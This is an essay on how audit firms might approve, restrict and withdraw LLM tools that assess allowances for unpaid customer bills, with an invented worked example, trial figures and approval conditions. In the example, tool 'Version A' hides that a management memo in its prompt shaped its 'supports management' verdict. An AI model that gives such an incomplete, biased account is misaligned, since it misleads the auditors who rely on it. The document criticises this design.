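Sometimes a firm doesn't have to choose between an accurate tool and one its auditors can understand. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that when data come in meaningful columns, simple models that people can read often perform about as well as opaque ones. That is encouraging for tools that analyse payment records and journal entries, but less so for tools that read contracts, where firms want LLMs.

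The FRC comes closer to the performance side, because it lets a firm use a closed component but suggests that it may need more testing. The tests should be varied, because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will perform badly. The firm may also obtain third-party assurance and still run its own tests for its own use. A working group that includes eight audit firms developed the guidance, which may help explain why it allows for the models such firms buy.

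The position is sound for choosing contracts, because the auditor gathers the real evidence afterwards. For a conclusion on a material estimate, it would rely too heavily on test results. The firm should therefore require that the auditor can support such a conclusion from the evidence alone, in which case the model itself can stay closed.

### Two versions of one tool

In an invented example, a furniture maker's customers owe it £29 million. Its management has made a £2.1 million allowance for bills that may never be paid, and the auditor has set materiality at £0.6 million. The audit firm is considering two versions of a tool that assesses such allowances. Both run on the same LLM and load the full list of bills.

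Version A opens with "supports management", followed by four fluent paragraphs about the company's long relationships with its customers. It doesn't mention that its prompt included a management memo forecasting that customers with bills over 90 days late would pay £1.1 million within eight weeks of the year-end.

Version B shows nothing until the auditor has recorded a range of reasonable allowances, based on how old the bills are and how much customers failed to pay in earlier years.

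| How late the bills are | Amount owed | Management's allowance | Auditor's low figure | Auditor's high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | £20m | £0.2m (1%) | £0.2m (1%) | £0.3m (1.5%) |
| 1 to 90 days | £5m | £0.3m (6%) | £0.5m (10%) | £0.6m (12%) |
| Over 90 days | £4m | £1.6m (40%) | £2.2m (55%) | £2.6m (65%) |
| Total | £29m | £2.1m | £2.9m | £3.5m |

Version B then lists its sources. It labels the memo as management's own forecast and puts it beside the bank receipts, which show that the customers with the oldest bills have paid only £0.3 million of the £1.1 million. The auditor has no reason to give up the range. When management's figure falls outside the auditor's range, ISA 540 measures the misstatement from the nearer end:

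minimum shortfall = £2.9m − £2.1m = £0.8m

The shortfall is more than materiality, so the auditor asks management to raise the allowance. An auditor using Version A could have the same bills and receipts in the file and never calculate the shortfall.

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What data did it use? | The full list of bills | The full list of bills |
| What else shaped the output? | Management's memo, which it hides | Management's memo, which it shows and lets the auditor switch off |
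| Can the auditor trace the conclusion? | Only to general statements about customers | To particular bills and receipts |
| Can the auditor overrule it? | Yes, but only after reading its verdict | Yes, and the auditor's range goes into the final schedule |

The firm tests whether decisions improve by giving 180 auditors one old allowance each, all materially too low. A third work without a tool, a third use Version A and a third use Version B.

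| Group | Auditors who caught the shortfall |
|---|---|
| No tool | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Version A | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Version B | 45 of 60 (75%) |

If Version A made no difference, a gap this large between it and no tool would appear in only about one trial in a hundred. Version B's lead over no tool is less certain, because chance could produce a gap that large in about one trial in ten. The firm should also check how often each group objects to adequate allowances, since a tool that made auditors object to every allowance would do very well in this trial.

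The firm should refuse Version A for assessing allowances. The memo pushes the output towards management's figure, and the auditor can't correct for this because they don't know about the memo. Even when the allowance is adequate, "supports management" adds little evidence, because the answer may largely repeat management's forecast. Disclosing the memo would help, but the memo would still influence the answer, and the auditor would still see the verdict first. Fixing both problems would produce something close to Version B. The firm could still approve Version A for collecting receipts and sorting bills by age if it can switch off the verdict.

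Version B deserves approval with restrictions. The auditor has already seen management's figure of £2.1 million in the draft accounts and may anchor on it, so the tool doesn't make the auditor fully independent of management. An auditor who wants to avoid an argument could also record a range of £2.0 million to £3.5 million, which contains management's figure and produces no misstatement. ISA 540 allows a range to include only amounts that the evidence supports, so a reviewer has to challenge the low end. Listing sources also doesn't prove that the tool based its answer on them.

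The firm might set these conditions.

- Teams use the tool only for unpaid customer bills, at companies with at least three years of payment records. Bank loans and other estimates need their own approval.
- Before the tool shows anything, the auditor records the range and the evidence for each end of it.
- The tool runs without management's memo first. If adding the memo changes the answer, the auditor finds out which facts in it caused the change and checks them.
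- The auditor reads the payment records of the largest overdue customers, whatever the tool reports.
- A manager who has not seen the tool's output reviews any range that contains management's figure only near its edge.
- Nobody changes the tool's settings or data source during an audit without reconsidering the planned work, as the NFRA staff advise.
- The vendor's contract gives the firm audit rights and access to documents that explain the tool, which the NFRA staff also recommend.

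### When to withdraw approval

The NFRA staff write that a firm can't assume a tool will stay reliable because it was validated before deployment. They want the firm to revalidate the tool after a material change, such as a model update, a new data source or a change of vendor. For Version B, the firm should suspend the tool until it has done so.

The firm should stop using the tool at once if, for example, it finds that an undisclosed document shaped an output, that an auditor's range did not reach the final schedule, or that the tool helped a team miss a material misstatement. In each case the firm also has to check other audits that relied on the tool.

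A gradual decline is harder to notice, so the firm needs a threshold for suspending the tool. Suppose it gives auditors 40 allowances with seeded errors every quarter and suspends Version B if they catch fewer than 24, or 60%, the rate auditors achieved without a tool. If the true rate is still 75%, the firm will suspend the tool by mistake in about 1% of quarters. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the firm has about an 87% chance of detecting the decline in a single quarter.

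The firm must also be able to withdraw the tool. The FRC reviewed the six largest firms and found that they generally did not monitor whether teams used only authorised, current tools. They relied on controls such as blocking downloads and removing old software remotely, and only some had written policies for retiring a tool. An online tool is easier to withdraw because the firm can switch it off for everyone.

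Teams in the middle of an audit then have to finish without it. A team using Version B would still have its own range and the evidence for it, so it could complete the work by hand, but a team using Version A would have to start its assessment of the allowance again.
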